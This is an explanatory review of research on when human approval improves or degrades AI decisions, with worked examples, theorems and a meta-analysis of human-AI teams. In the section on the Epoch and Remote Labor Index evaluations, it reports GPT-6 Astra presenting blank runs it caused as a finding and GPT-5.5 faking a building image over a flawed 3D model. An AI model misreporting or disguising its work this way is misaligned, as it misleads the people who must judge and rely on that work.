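# Whether people remain a bottleneck in human-AI systems once AI outperforms them

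## What it means for a person to be the bottleneck

In a human-AI system, a person and an AI system both contribute to one decision or piece of work. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, or a loan officer looks at a computed score before signing. Often nothing happens until the person accepts the AI's output. This approval step makes sense while the person is the better judge, because it catches the AI's mistakes. When the AI becomes the better judge, the person becomes a bottleneck, because the same step can replace good answers with worse ones or hold up work that the AI finished long ago.

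In 2025 Nori and colleagues tested a Microsoft system built from language models on 304 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of them, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of where AI has and has not passed human experts, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that the comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. The cases were extreme, the physicians were generalists, and the rules barred them from using a search engine or asking a colleague, which any working doctor can do.

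Nori's physicians and the AI system worked separately, and nobody had to approve a diagnosis. Suppose a hospital instead gave such cases to the system and required one of those physicians to sign off on each diagnosis. If the physician signed everything, the results would be the same as the system's but would arrive later. If the physician overrode the system whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall to the physician's own level, about 20%. To improve on the system, the physician would have to spot some of the 15 to 20% of diagnoses it gets wrong, know the right answer in those cases, and leave nearly all the others alone. A physician who gets one case in five right may be able to do this, but it is a different skill from diagnosing, and the scores above do not measure it.

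### Positions and yardsticks

The physician in this hospital is *in the loop*, meaning the system cannot act until a person decides or approves. A person *on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. When people are *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody follows its individual decisions, though people may still have chosen the system, set its limits and read the monthly figures. Only the in-the-loop arrangement adds the person's working time to every case. A person on the loop who reacts slowly does not delay the system, but may step in too late to change the outcome.

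These are formal roles, and people do not always carry them out. A doctor who signs every diagnosis without reading it is officially in the loop but effectively almost out of it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

There are also two ways to judge whether the combination works, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same hospital. *Augmentation* means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the person with AI does better than the person alone and also better than the AI alone. Many researchers say "complementarity" for synergy, among them Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They define it through losses, a loss being a measure of error over a set of cases whose true answers are known:

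joint loss < the smaller of (person's loss, AI's loss)

A person is an *accuracy bottleneck* when the joint loss is larger than the AI's loss, so the person's contribution makes the result worse than the AI's alone.

AI can augment people who are still an accuracy bottleneck. If doctors alone get 60% of cases right, the AI alone 90% and the two together 80%, a hospital can truthfully report that AI made its doctors much better, even though the AI would have done better still without them. Claims that AI "helps" professionals usually compare professionals with and without AI, so they don't show whether the AI would do better alone. This matters in practice because a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human-AI combinations often do worse than the better of the two alone.

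### Losing accuracy and losing time

"Bottleneck" can also refer to a second, separate problem, the *speed bottleneck*, in which the person's part is the slowest stage and limits how much the whole system can do. Two invented insurance offices show how one problem can exist without the other. Both use the same AI system, which judges 90 in 100 claims correctly, and both require an officer to approve each judgment.

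In the Leeds office 100 claims arrive each day, and the officer could comfortably handle 200, so no claim waits. The system alone would get 90 of the 100 right, and the officer alone would get 80. On a typical day the officer overrides the system (rejects its recommendation) 12 times, correcting four wrong recommendations and replacing eight right ones with wrong decisions. The office ends the day with 90 + 4 − 8 = 86 correct decisions, four fewer than the system would make alone, so Leeds has an accuracy bottleneck but no speed bottleneck.

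The York officer is more careful. In every 100 claims, this officer corrects four of the system's errors and introduces one, so York gets 93% right. This is synergy, because the system and the officer would each get fewer right alone. But each claim takes six minutes to check, so the officer can check only 80 in an eight-hour day, and York receives 1,000. The office issues 80 decisions, about 74 of them correct, and 920 claimants wait. Without the officer, the system would have issued all 1,000 decisions the same day, 900 right and 100 wrong. The officer is a bottleneck on York's speed but not on its accuracy.

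The number of answers a person and an AI get right together always equals the number the AI gets right alone, plus the errors the person corrects, minus the correct answers the person spoils. Swapping one wrong answer for another doesn't change the total. The person is an accuracy bottleneck exactly when they spoil more answers than they correct, however accurate they would be alone. A person who is less accurate than the AI can therefore improve the joint result by intervening rarely and well.

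The two offices need different remedies. York could hire twelve more officers and clear its queue, or send only the doubtful claims for review. Hiring wouldn't help Leeds, because new officers with the same habits would introduce errors at the same rate. Its officer needs to override less often or learn which overrides improve decisions. York must also choose between 100 wrong decisions today and 920 late ones, and it can't make this choice from accuracy figures. Speed probably matters more for a broken windscreen, but it may not for a disputed disability claim.

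York would be a plain success by the standard measure of synergy. Ferrario and colleagues object that complementarity doesn't reflect the size of the gain or the effort, training and extra decision time it requires. They want researchers to aim for "efficient complementarity", where the gain is worth what it takes to achieve it. They also point out that the measure is relative, so a person and a machine that both perform very badly can achieve complementarity by performing slightly less badly together.

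Their other complaint, which matters even more to anyone running such an office, is that the measure needs the true answers, and nobody has them at the moment of decision. The machine looked wrong to the Leeds officer on twelve occasions, and the officer could not tell at the time which eight were mistakes and which four were rescues. If the office never reopens a rejected claim, it may never find out.

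### Better than people at what?

So far the AI has been assumed to be the better judge. Whether it is depends on the task, and often on how long the task takes. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison from Stanford's 2025 AI Index in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on research-engineering problems with a two-hour limit. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Models have improved a great deal since, and the point at which experts overtake them has surely moved.

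Two results from November 2026 show that the evidence remains mixed even with much stronger systems. In one, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried out six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of general capability.

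An earlier round, from October, covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the checklist they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output had a human submitted it.

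In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who knows how such experiments work would stop that report, which would otherwise be published. On work like this, the person is not a bottleneck on accuracy, although reading every draft closely may still be the slowest stage of the process.

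Epoch also dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that AI has mastered almost guarantees failure on the tasks that remain. The headline result is therefore good evidence of where people are still needed, but weaker evidence of how much of the organisation's work AI could take over.

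The other November result comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, graphic design and data analysis. Human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, compare each AI deliverable with one that a paid professional made for the same brief, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Within eight months Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about double GPT-6 Astra's 20.8%, according to Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

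That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, but the professional is still ahead on roughly three projects in five. A client who always hired the professional would pay for many projects where the AI did as well or better. It therefore makes sense to choose project by project, which means somebody has to judge the work.

AI judges could not inspect the work closely enough, at least with the models available in mid-2026. They ranked the competing models in the right order, but The Decoder reports that they put GPT-5.5's score almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. Catching that requires opening the 3D model in the right software and inspecting the geometry. Human review is useful here if the reviewer does this, but approving the project after a glance at the picture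 only adds delay.

The gaps are also getting harder to find. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes after early use of the model that it is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. He adds that the shortfalls are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. A reviewer's checklist of typical machine mistakes therefore goes out of date.

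Where AI replaces people, it also does so unevenly across tasks. In a survey of US workers by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, reported by 7.1% of respondents. Epoch AI cautions that workers whose tasks AI takes over have not necessarily lost their jobs.

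### Three questions

For any one task, we can ask whether the person's part lowers the quality of the result and, separately, whether it limits the speed. A hospital or an insurer with good records could answer both questions, and the answers may well differ between two tasks done by the same person.

A third, harder question is whether human approval is only temporary if the person lowers quality or limits speed. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks people working with AI will outperform AI alone for a while, then fall behind it. "As with chess it will eventually be more efficient to use AIs alone", he told Jones (2025) in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. Hong and colleagues expect much the same to happen at Epoch, task by task, as AI reaches the full staff standard on each one.

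Both forecasts treat approval as a way to get better or faster answers, but some approvals exist for other reasons. A patient may want a doctor who can be held responsible, and a law may require a named official to sign. If requiring a signature made the system slower or less accurate, the hospital or legislature would still have to decide whether the requirement was worth that loss.

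## Theory: when a weaker human partner can still improve a stronger AI

A weaker human partner can correct more of the AI's answers than they spoil only if they have some sign of which ones to change. The simplest setting to start with offers no such sign.

### Two votes

Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer yes or no to the same question, and we see only their answers. The doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 95%. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong, and it is the doctor about eight times as often as the AI. The best rule is therefore to always follow the AI, so the doctor's answer never changes the decision.

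Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out the general version, for a group whose members want the same thing but differ in how often they are right. Every member's vote gets a weight, and the side with the larger total wins. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, state it, the best weight for a member who is right with probability p is the log-odds of being right:

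weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Someone who guesses by flipping a coin gets a weight of zero. A person who is right 70% of the time gets ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and the AI, which is right 95% of the time, gets ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Three such people can't outvote the AI even if they all agree, because their weights add up to only 2.54. Four can, with a combined weight of 3.39, but only if they are unanimous.

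Even when four such people all contradict the AI, they are right only about 61% of the time. This would happen in about 197 of 10,000 cases, and the four would be right in 120 of them and wrong in 77. The AI and the four people together are therefore right 95.4% of the time, compared with 95% for the AI alone, which is a small gain for the work of four people.

The weights are optimal only if the voters' errors are independent, each voter's accuracy is known, and the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes. Berend and Kontorovich regard independence as the truly restrictive assumption. Four doctors who trained at the same school and are reading the same blurred scan will tend to make the same mistake, so their votes provide less information than four independent votes would.

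The assumption that all answers are equally likely is easier to fix, but it can't be ignored. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both assess the patient and flag it, the chance is 83.1%.

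The rarity of the disease works like a third voter. In log-odds, it puts a weight of 6.9 on "healthy". A flag puts 4.2 on "ill", so one flag isn't enough to overcome the rarity but two are. In a population of 100,000, acting on the AI's flags alone would produce 999 false alarms and miss 30 of the 100 sick people. Acting only when both flag the patient produces about 10 false alarms and misses 51. The number of errors falls from 1,029 to 61, even though the doctor is no better than the AI and contributes nothing except a yes or no. (Whether a hospital should accept 21 more missed patients to get rid of those false alarms is another matter, since counting errors treats them all as equally bad.)

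Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make the same point about simple rules in general. Diagnosing a disease only when both partners agree can help when the disease is rare, and diagnosing it when either says yes can help when it is common. Following the better partner is therefore the right rule for two votes on an evenly balanced question, but a rather bad one for screening.

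### Confidence, and cases of different kinds

A bare yes or no from the AI leaves out how likely it is to be right on that case. An AI that is right 95% of the time on average is probably more reliable on some cases than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases it gets 890 of 900 easy ones right and 60 of 100 hard ones, or 950 in total. If it attaches an accurate confidence score to each answer, the weights can change from case to case. On a hard case the AI's vote then weighs only 0.41, and the 70% doctor outvotes it. If the doctor is equally good on easy and hard cases and decides the hard ones, the pair gets 890 + 70 = 960 right, because the confidence scores show when to rely on the doctor.

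Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how useful confidence is when combining human and AI answers. They showed 4,800 distorted pictures to 145 people, who sorted them into 16 categories such as bear, oven and bicycle, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks labelled the same pictures. A statistical model then combined one person's answer with one network's.

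On the most distorted pictures, combining the answers alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the network's confidence instead raised it to 70.7%. Using both confidence scores and correcting for the mistakes each side typically makes raised it to 74.8%. No participant saw a network's answer, so these figures measure how much useful information the two sets of responses contain together, not whether a person who saw the network's answer would use it successfully.

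Combining people and networks also helped because they made different mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues estimated that the correlation between underlying scores was about 0.4 for a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. A second person mostly repeats the first person's errors, so a network can be worth adding even if it is less accurate than the second person would have been. For the same reason, a person can be worth adding to a network that is more accurate than they are.

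Steyvers and colleagues found only a "relatively narrow band" of accuracy differences in which the mixed pair came out ahead, and the band was still limited when they assumed no correlation between the person and the network. However, they required the mixed pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, whereas synergy only requires it to beat one person and one network. Two networks, properly combined, should do at least as well as one, so a mixed pair can fail this test even when the person improves a single AI. Their test is arguably more practical, though, because anyone who can afford a person to check an AI can usually afford a second AI.

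Confidence helps because it separates the cases where one partner is strong from those where that partner is weak. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) models those differences directly. It divides cases into kinds, called regimes, and gives the person and the AI separate losses in each. The team's loss in each regime lies between the person's and the AI's, depending on how much weight the person's view gets. In the paper's three worked examples, there are two equally common regimes, and the average loss is always 0.75 for the person and 0.50 for the AI.

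| Example | Person's loss on each kind | AI's loss on each kind | Weight on the person's view | Team's loss on each kind | Team's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.94 and 0.64 | 0.79 |
| B | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.51 and 0.54 | 0.53 |
| C | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.44 and 0.46 | 0.45 |

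In example A, the team relies on the person exactly where the person is weak, and does worse than either partner alone. In example B, the team sensibly leans on the AI for the first kind of case and on the person for the second, but still doesn't beat the AI. Synergy was possible there, since a team that relied entirely on the better partner for each kind of case would have a loss of 0.425. Example C has the same reliance pattern as example B, but the partners' strengths are further apart, and the team beats the AI by 0.05.

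Donahue and colleagues also proved that synergy is impossible in this model under either of two conditions, which Ferrario (2026) summarises in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. The first is that both partners' losses are the same on every kind of case, and the second is that one partner is at least as good as the other on every kind. A higher average accuracy is therefore not enough to justify removing the person on grounds of accuracy, because an AI that is much better on average can still gain from a person who beats it on one kind of case.

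In Example C, however, the team does worse than the person alone on the second kind of case, with a loss of 0.46 compared with 0.35. If the kinds of case are groups of patients, one group was better off before the AI was introduced. Donahue and colleagues treat this as a fairness problem, because the kinds of case may correspond to race or gender.

Ferrario measures teams against a stricter standard, a perfect referee who picks whichever partner is closer to the truth in each case. A team that always ends up adopting one partner's answer can match the referee at best. In the earlier example, the 95% AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and if errors are independent, the 70% doctor is right in 35 of those. The referee would score 98.5%, which is the maximum for any arrangement in which the doctor either accepts the AI's answer or replaces it with their own. With only the two answers to go on,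 the best rule scores 95%. Any improvement on that depends on knowing which partner to believe in a particular case.

### Why no general rule is safe

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that a fixed formula for combining each partner's honest confidence scores can't, in general, close that gap.

The theorem assumes that both partners are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which a partner gives an 80% chance, 80% turn out positive. A strategy is any fixed rule, simple or complicated, that turns the two partners' probabilities into a yes or no, such as averaging them or going with the more confident partner. The theorem shows that every such rule will do worse than the *less accurate* partner in some situations, unless it amounts to going with the same partner every time.

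The method of their proof makes it possible to build a small example. Here are 34 invented patients.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 12 | ill | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | ill | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 3 | healthy | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | healthy | 40% | 80% | 60% |

Both partners are perfectly calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives 15 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 12 of them are. Each partner alone gets five patients wrong when any probability above 50% is treated as ill. Averaging their probabilities gets six wrong, because all the healthy patients are then classified as ill. Going with the more confident partner produces the same six errors.

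Knowing that the patient is healthy whenever one partner's estimate is 80% and the other's is 40% would fix the problem. Neither partner can learn this from their own record, however honest they are about their confidence. A hospital could see it in its records if it had stored both estimates along with the eventual diagnosis.

Peng and colleagues identify two things that make collaboration work when it does. One is independence between the partners' errors, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI. The other is data on how the two behave jointly, which the hospital's records would provide. They also find one exception to the theorem, which is that a partner who is calibrated and completely certain can always safely overrule the other. A person can therefore safely have the job of catching only obvious errors, although in practice people who feel certain are sometimes wrong. Being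 95% sure isn't enough, because the 95% may no longer hold in the cases where the other partner disagrees.

The theorem covers yes/no decisions where only the number of errors counts, and it doesn't obviously extend to questions with several possible answers. It also fails for squared error, where averaging the two estimates never does worse than the worse partner. The theorem concerns only what can be guaranteed, so averaging may still work well in a particular clinic, but nobody can know that without checking the clinic's own data.

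Collecting those data takes time, and the AI may change in the meantime. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a person who doesn't know how good the AI is. Their example is a scientist who can easily get a language model's forecasts for any number of experiments, but must run the experiments to find out how good the forecasts are.

If the scientist knew exactly how good the model was, any new information in its forecasts would help. If they don't know, they can still guarantee an improvement when the model's errors are unrelated to their own or tend to go in the opposite direction. When the errors tend to go in the same direction, an improvement is guaranteed only if the model is accurate enough, and the scientist unreliable enough, to make up for it. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation, because the main reason to use the AI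 is then that the person is unreliable.

On forecasting and social science benchmarks, predictions from people and language models had positively correlated errors, so real forecasters are in the difficult situation. Telling the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

### What the person already knows

One reason people and AIs make the same errors is that they look at the same evidence. Amin and colleagues build a model around this. For example, an estate agent and an AI might both estimate what a house will sell for. There are many clues to the price, such as the floor area, recent sales on the street, the state of the roof and a smell of damp, and each is a bit misleading by itself. The agent and the AI have each seen some of the clues, and each averages what those clues suggest to produce a single estimate.

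The quality of an estimate is its precision, one divided by the variance of its error. Someone who sees twice as many clues has twice the precision. The model has three precisions: τ₀ for what everybody knows before looking at the house (such as typical prices in the town), τ_H for the agent's estimate, and τ_A for the AI's. The loss is the average squared error, so it falls as precision rises.

The fourth number is the information overlap, λ, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the AI uses 100 clues and the agent has seen 45 of them, the overlap is 0.45. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap is a property of the field of work and stays roughly the same from one AI generation to the next, because a better model uses more clues from the same pool and the agent already knows about the same fraction of them. That seems reasonable as long as the pool stays fixed.

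They then split the effect of giving the agent an AI into two parts:

agent's loss alone − team's loss = value of the AI's new information − cost of misusing it

The value is what a perfect reasoner would gain from the AI's estimate on top of what the agent already knows. The cost is how far the agent's actual use of the estimate falls short of perfect. If the cost is larger than the value, the agent would do better without the AI. (The split holds for squared error and for some other standard measures of loss, but not for every measure.)

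The misuse they study is correlation neglect, treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. The agent has already raised their estimate because of the new kitchen. The AI's estimate is also high, partly because of the kitchen. The agent takes this as confirmation and raises their estimate again, so the kitchen counts twice. Enke and Zimmermann found correlation neglect in laboratory experiments on how people combine information from several sources, and Agarwal and colleagues found it among radiologists working with AI.

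In the model, the agent knows exactly how precise both estimates are and makes no other mistake. They simply weight each estimate by its precision, as if the two had nothing in common. The losses are then:

agent alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

real team: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term of the team's loss is what the agent would achieve if the two estimates really were independent. The second is the penalty for the overlap. A perfect reasoner who knew about the overlap would instead achieve:

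ideal combination: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H + f), where f = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

Here f is the precision of the part of the AI's estimate that is new to the agent.

One of the paper's examples sets the prior precision and the agent's precision to 1 and the overlap to 0.45. When the AI's precision is also 1, T is 3, and the team's loss is 1/3 + 0.9/9 = 0.433. The agent and the AI each have a loss of 0.50 alone, so this is synergy. When the AI's precision is 2, T is 4, and the team's loss is 1/4 + 1.8/16 = 0.3625. The agent's loss alone is still 0.50, but the AI's is now 0.333, which is lower than the team's, so the agent has become an accuracy bottleneck.

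| AI's precision | Agent alone | AI alone | Real team | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.472 | 0.461 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.420 |
| 1.55 | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.373 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.331 |
| 2.22 | 0.500 | 0.310 | 0.349 | 0.310 |

The crossover is at a precision of about 1.55. The AI has to be quite a bit better than the agent before the agent becomes a burden. The AI also improves the agent's performance in every row, by a growing margin, so comparing agents with and without the AI would never reveal the crossover.

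When the AI's precision is 2, the agent gives their own estimate a weight of 0.25, about four times too much. A perfect reasoner would still use that estimate, but with a weight of about 0.06, because the AI's estimate already contains nearly all the information in it.

Even the ideal combination in the table uses only the agent's and the AI's final estimates. If they instead pooled all their clues and counted each clue once, the model implies that the loss would fall from 0.331 to 0.323. The difference is larger when the partners are evenly matched. At an AI precision of 1, pooling the clues lowers the loss from 0.420 to 0.392. This suggests that the agent should see which clues the AI used, not only the price it arrived at.

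With the other precisions still at 1, the best arrangement also depends on the overlap. If the overlap is below 0.5, as in the table, even a very weak AI helps the agent, because most of what it contributes is new. Between 0.5 and 0.75, a very weak AI makes the agent worse, because it mostly repeats what the agent already knows and the agent mistakes the repetition for confirmation. At an overlap of 0.67, for example, the agent alone is best until the AI's precision reaches 0.68, the team is best from 0.68 to 1.10, and the AI alone is best above that. If the overlap is above 0.75, the team is never best, and the agency should use the agent alone until the AI's precision passes the agent's, then the AI alone.

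### Is automation inevitable?

Amin and colleagues conclude from this that "automation is inevitable" as AI improves. For any overlap above zero, there is some level of AI precision beyond which the AI alone beats both the agent and the team. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion also assumes that agents never get better at using the AI and that the AI can keep improving until it reaches the threshold. Both assumptions are open to question.

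The paper's introduction limits the claim to "stagnant human use of AI". According to the paper, training or better interfaces should push the threshold up. A perfect reasoner has no threshold. The ideal column in the table is never above the AI column, because someone who combines the estimates correctly can always give their own view as little weight as it deserves. In this model, the agent becomes an accuracy bottleneck only because of how they use the AI.

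At an AI precision of 2, even the perfect reasoner improves on the AI by only about 0.002. At 2.22 the gain is zero, because the AI then has every clue that the agent has. Any agent could match the AI by repeating its estimate, without learning any statistics. Training the agent could therefore add at most about 0.002 at a precision of 2, and the agency would still have to pay the agent and wait for the agent to finish.

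People may also learn to correct the AI less. Campagner and colleagues show that synergy depends on each partner's ability to spot and correct the other's errors, and they examine this in seven clinical case studies. They describe a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI gradually reduces the human corrections that synergy needs. A doctor who has seen the AI be right 50 times in a row has less reason to check the next case carefully. Amin and colleagues' model leaves this out because its agent never stops contributing.

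The assumption about the AI makes the word "inevitable" hard to justify. The paper's charts put no upper limit on the AI's precision, but the model does, because the AI gets its precision only from the clues it can reach. If the agent's precision is 1 and the overlap is 0.45, the AI's precision can't exceed 1/0.45 ≈ 2.22, and it equals that limit only if the AI can reach everything the agent knows.

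Now suppose the AI can use only 60% of the agent's information, such as the floor plan and the sales records, because the other 40% comes from walking around the house. The shared clues make up 45% of everything the AI can reach, so its precision can't exceed 0.6/0.45 = 1.33, which is below the crossover at 1.55. When the AI has used everything available to it, its loss is 0.429 and the team's is 0.408. The agency should therefore keep the agent permanently, even though the agent still double-counts the kitchen. With these numbers, the AI overtakes the team only if it can reach about 70% of what the agent knows.

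In this model, automation becomes more accurate than a human-AI team if people keep misusing the AI and know little that it can't find out. If they know things the AI can't find out, automation may never become more accurate, even if people never improve.

What the AI can reach isn't fixed either. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that new sensors or types of data would change the overlap. An agency could tell its agents to photograph every room and type "smells of damp" into a form, and each entry would raise the limit on the AI's accuracy. Eventually the agents' own estimates would add nothing, although someone would still have to visit the house to collect the information.

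## Laboratory experiments: human-AI teams compared with the better partner alone

A person who weighed an AI's advice perfectly would never make the team score lower than the AI alone. Experiments can show whether real people manage this only if they also test the AI by itself.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. They searched three databases, screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each paper had to describe an original experiment and report all three results. It also had to give the number of participants and the spread of their scores, or enough information to work these out. The 74 papers described 106 experiments, which produced 370 effect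 sizes because many experiments tried several kinds of AI help or measured several outcomes.

For each result, the researchers calculated Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If people's accuracy on a task typically varies by 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that the team scored 2.3 points below the comparison score. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Ten results from one experiment provide less evidence than ten results from ten experiments, so the statistical model grouped the effect sizes by experiment. It also allowed the true effect to differ between experiments, which makes sense when some participants are doctors reading scans and others are online workers sorting photographs.

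| Comparison | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against the better partner | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where the AI alone beat the person | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – where the person alone beat the AI | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| – decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Team against the person alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
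| Team against the AI alone | 370 | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |

On average, people performed better with AI than alone, but human-AI teams performed worse than the better partner alone. The average effect size for teams against the better partner, −0.23, stays between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single effect size, experiment or paper is left out.

The average doesn't reliably predict the result in any particular workplace, though. About 74% of the variation between results comes from real differences between experiments, about 24% from real differences within the same experiment, and only about 2% from sampling error. The team outperformed both partners in 140 of the 315 results that measured accuracy on decision tasks. The best predictor of whether a team gained or lost was which partner was better alone. Teams did about half a standard deviation worse than the better partner alone when that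 partner was the AI, and better by about the same amount when it was the person.

The last row of the table compares teams with AI alone. The estimate is 0.30 in the teams' favour, just short of statistical significance, although MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, reported that teams "didn't surpass the capabilities of AI systems operating on their own". Most of this advantage comes from tasks where the AI was weak, so it doesn't justify keeping people on tasks where the AI is strong. But it means that replacing every team in the sample with its AI would probably not have raised the average score.

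Participants in decision tasks chose from a set of options or gave a number, and those in creation tasks produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Results differed significantly between the two kinds of task, but the gain on creation tasks was not itself significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work mixes parts where people are better, such as having the idea, with routine filling-in that an AI does as well or better. This explanation is still a guess, since only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks.

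Many researchers in those years tried to make AI advice easier to judge by showing an explanation or a confidence score. Neither made a significant difference. Teams that saw explanations scored −0.25 against the better partner, and teams that didn't scored −0.21. The figures were −0.12 with confidence scores and −0.29 without them. Expert and non-expert participants both scored −0.23. Confidence improved the combined answers a good deal in the experiment with distorted pictures by Steyvers and colleagues, but there a statistical model combined the answers, whereas here people had to do it in their heads.

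### Hotel reviews and birds

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong shows the split between strong and weak partners especially well. Online workers did several classification tasks with an AI's prediction beside each case, and some also read descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of case. The interface, the pool of workers and the AI's accuracy were the same in every task.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Team |
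|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, participants changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For every 100 bird images, they corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors.

To explain this, Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. On this account, people who are worse at the task do harm when they intervene because they make that decision less well.

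A rough calculation supports them. If the errors of people and AI were independent, at least one of the two would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Choosing the correct answer whenever either partner was right would therefore have added about 15 points to the better partner's score on reviews and 14 on birds. Participants achieved about two-thirds of this possible gain on birds and none of it on reviews.

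Another possible explanation for the hotel result is that participants chose badly between their own opinion and the AI's because their own opinion contained almost no information. A score of 55% on a yes-or-no question is barely better than chance, and someone who guesses right by luck can't tell that they did. If so, training participants to judge their own confidence would do little good. They would have scored 73% by accepting every AI prediction.

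### What the 2024 results leave open

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The weaker partner therefore usually made the decision when the AI was better, but not when the person was better. The gap between −0.54 and +0.46 could come from this arrangement as easily as from people's self-knowledge. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need experiments in which the AI decides and the person advises, and the sample contains hardly any. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance.

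Every study had to score the human and the AI separately, which excluded tasks that one of them can't do at all without the other. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent a few very serious errors.

Most of the AI in these experiments is old. The search ended in June 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared, and many of the systems were simple statistical models. Teams with such "shallow" models scored −0.59 against the better partner, while teams with deep-learning systems scored −0.02. For 65 of the effect sizes, researchers simulated the AI instead of using a working system. The results seemed to improve with time, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to −0.47, +0.01 and +0.11 in the next three years.

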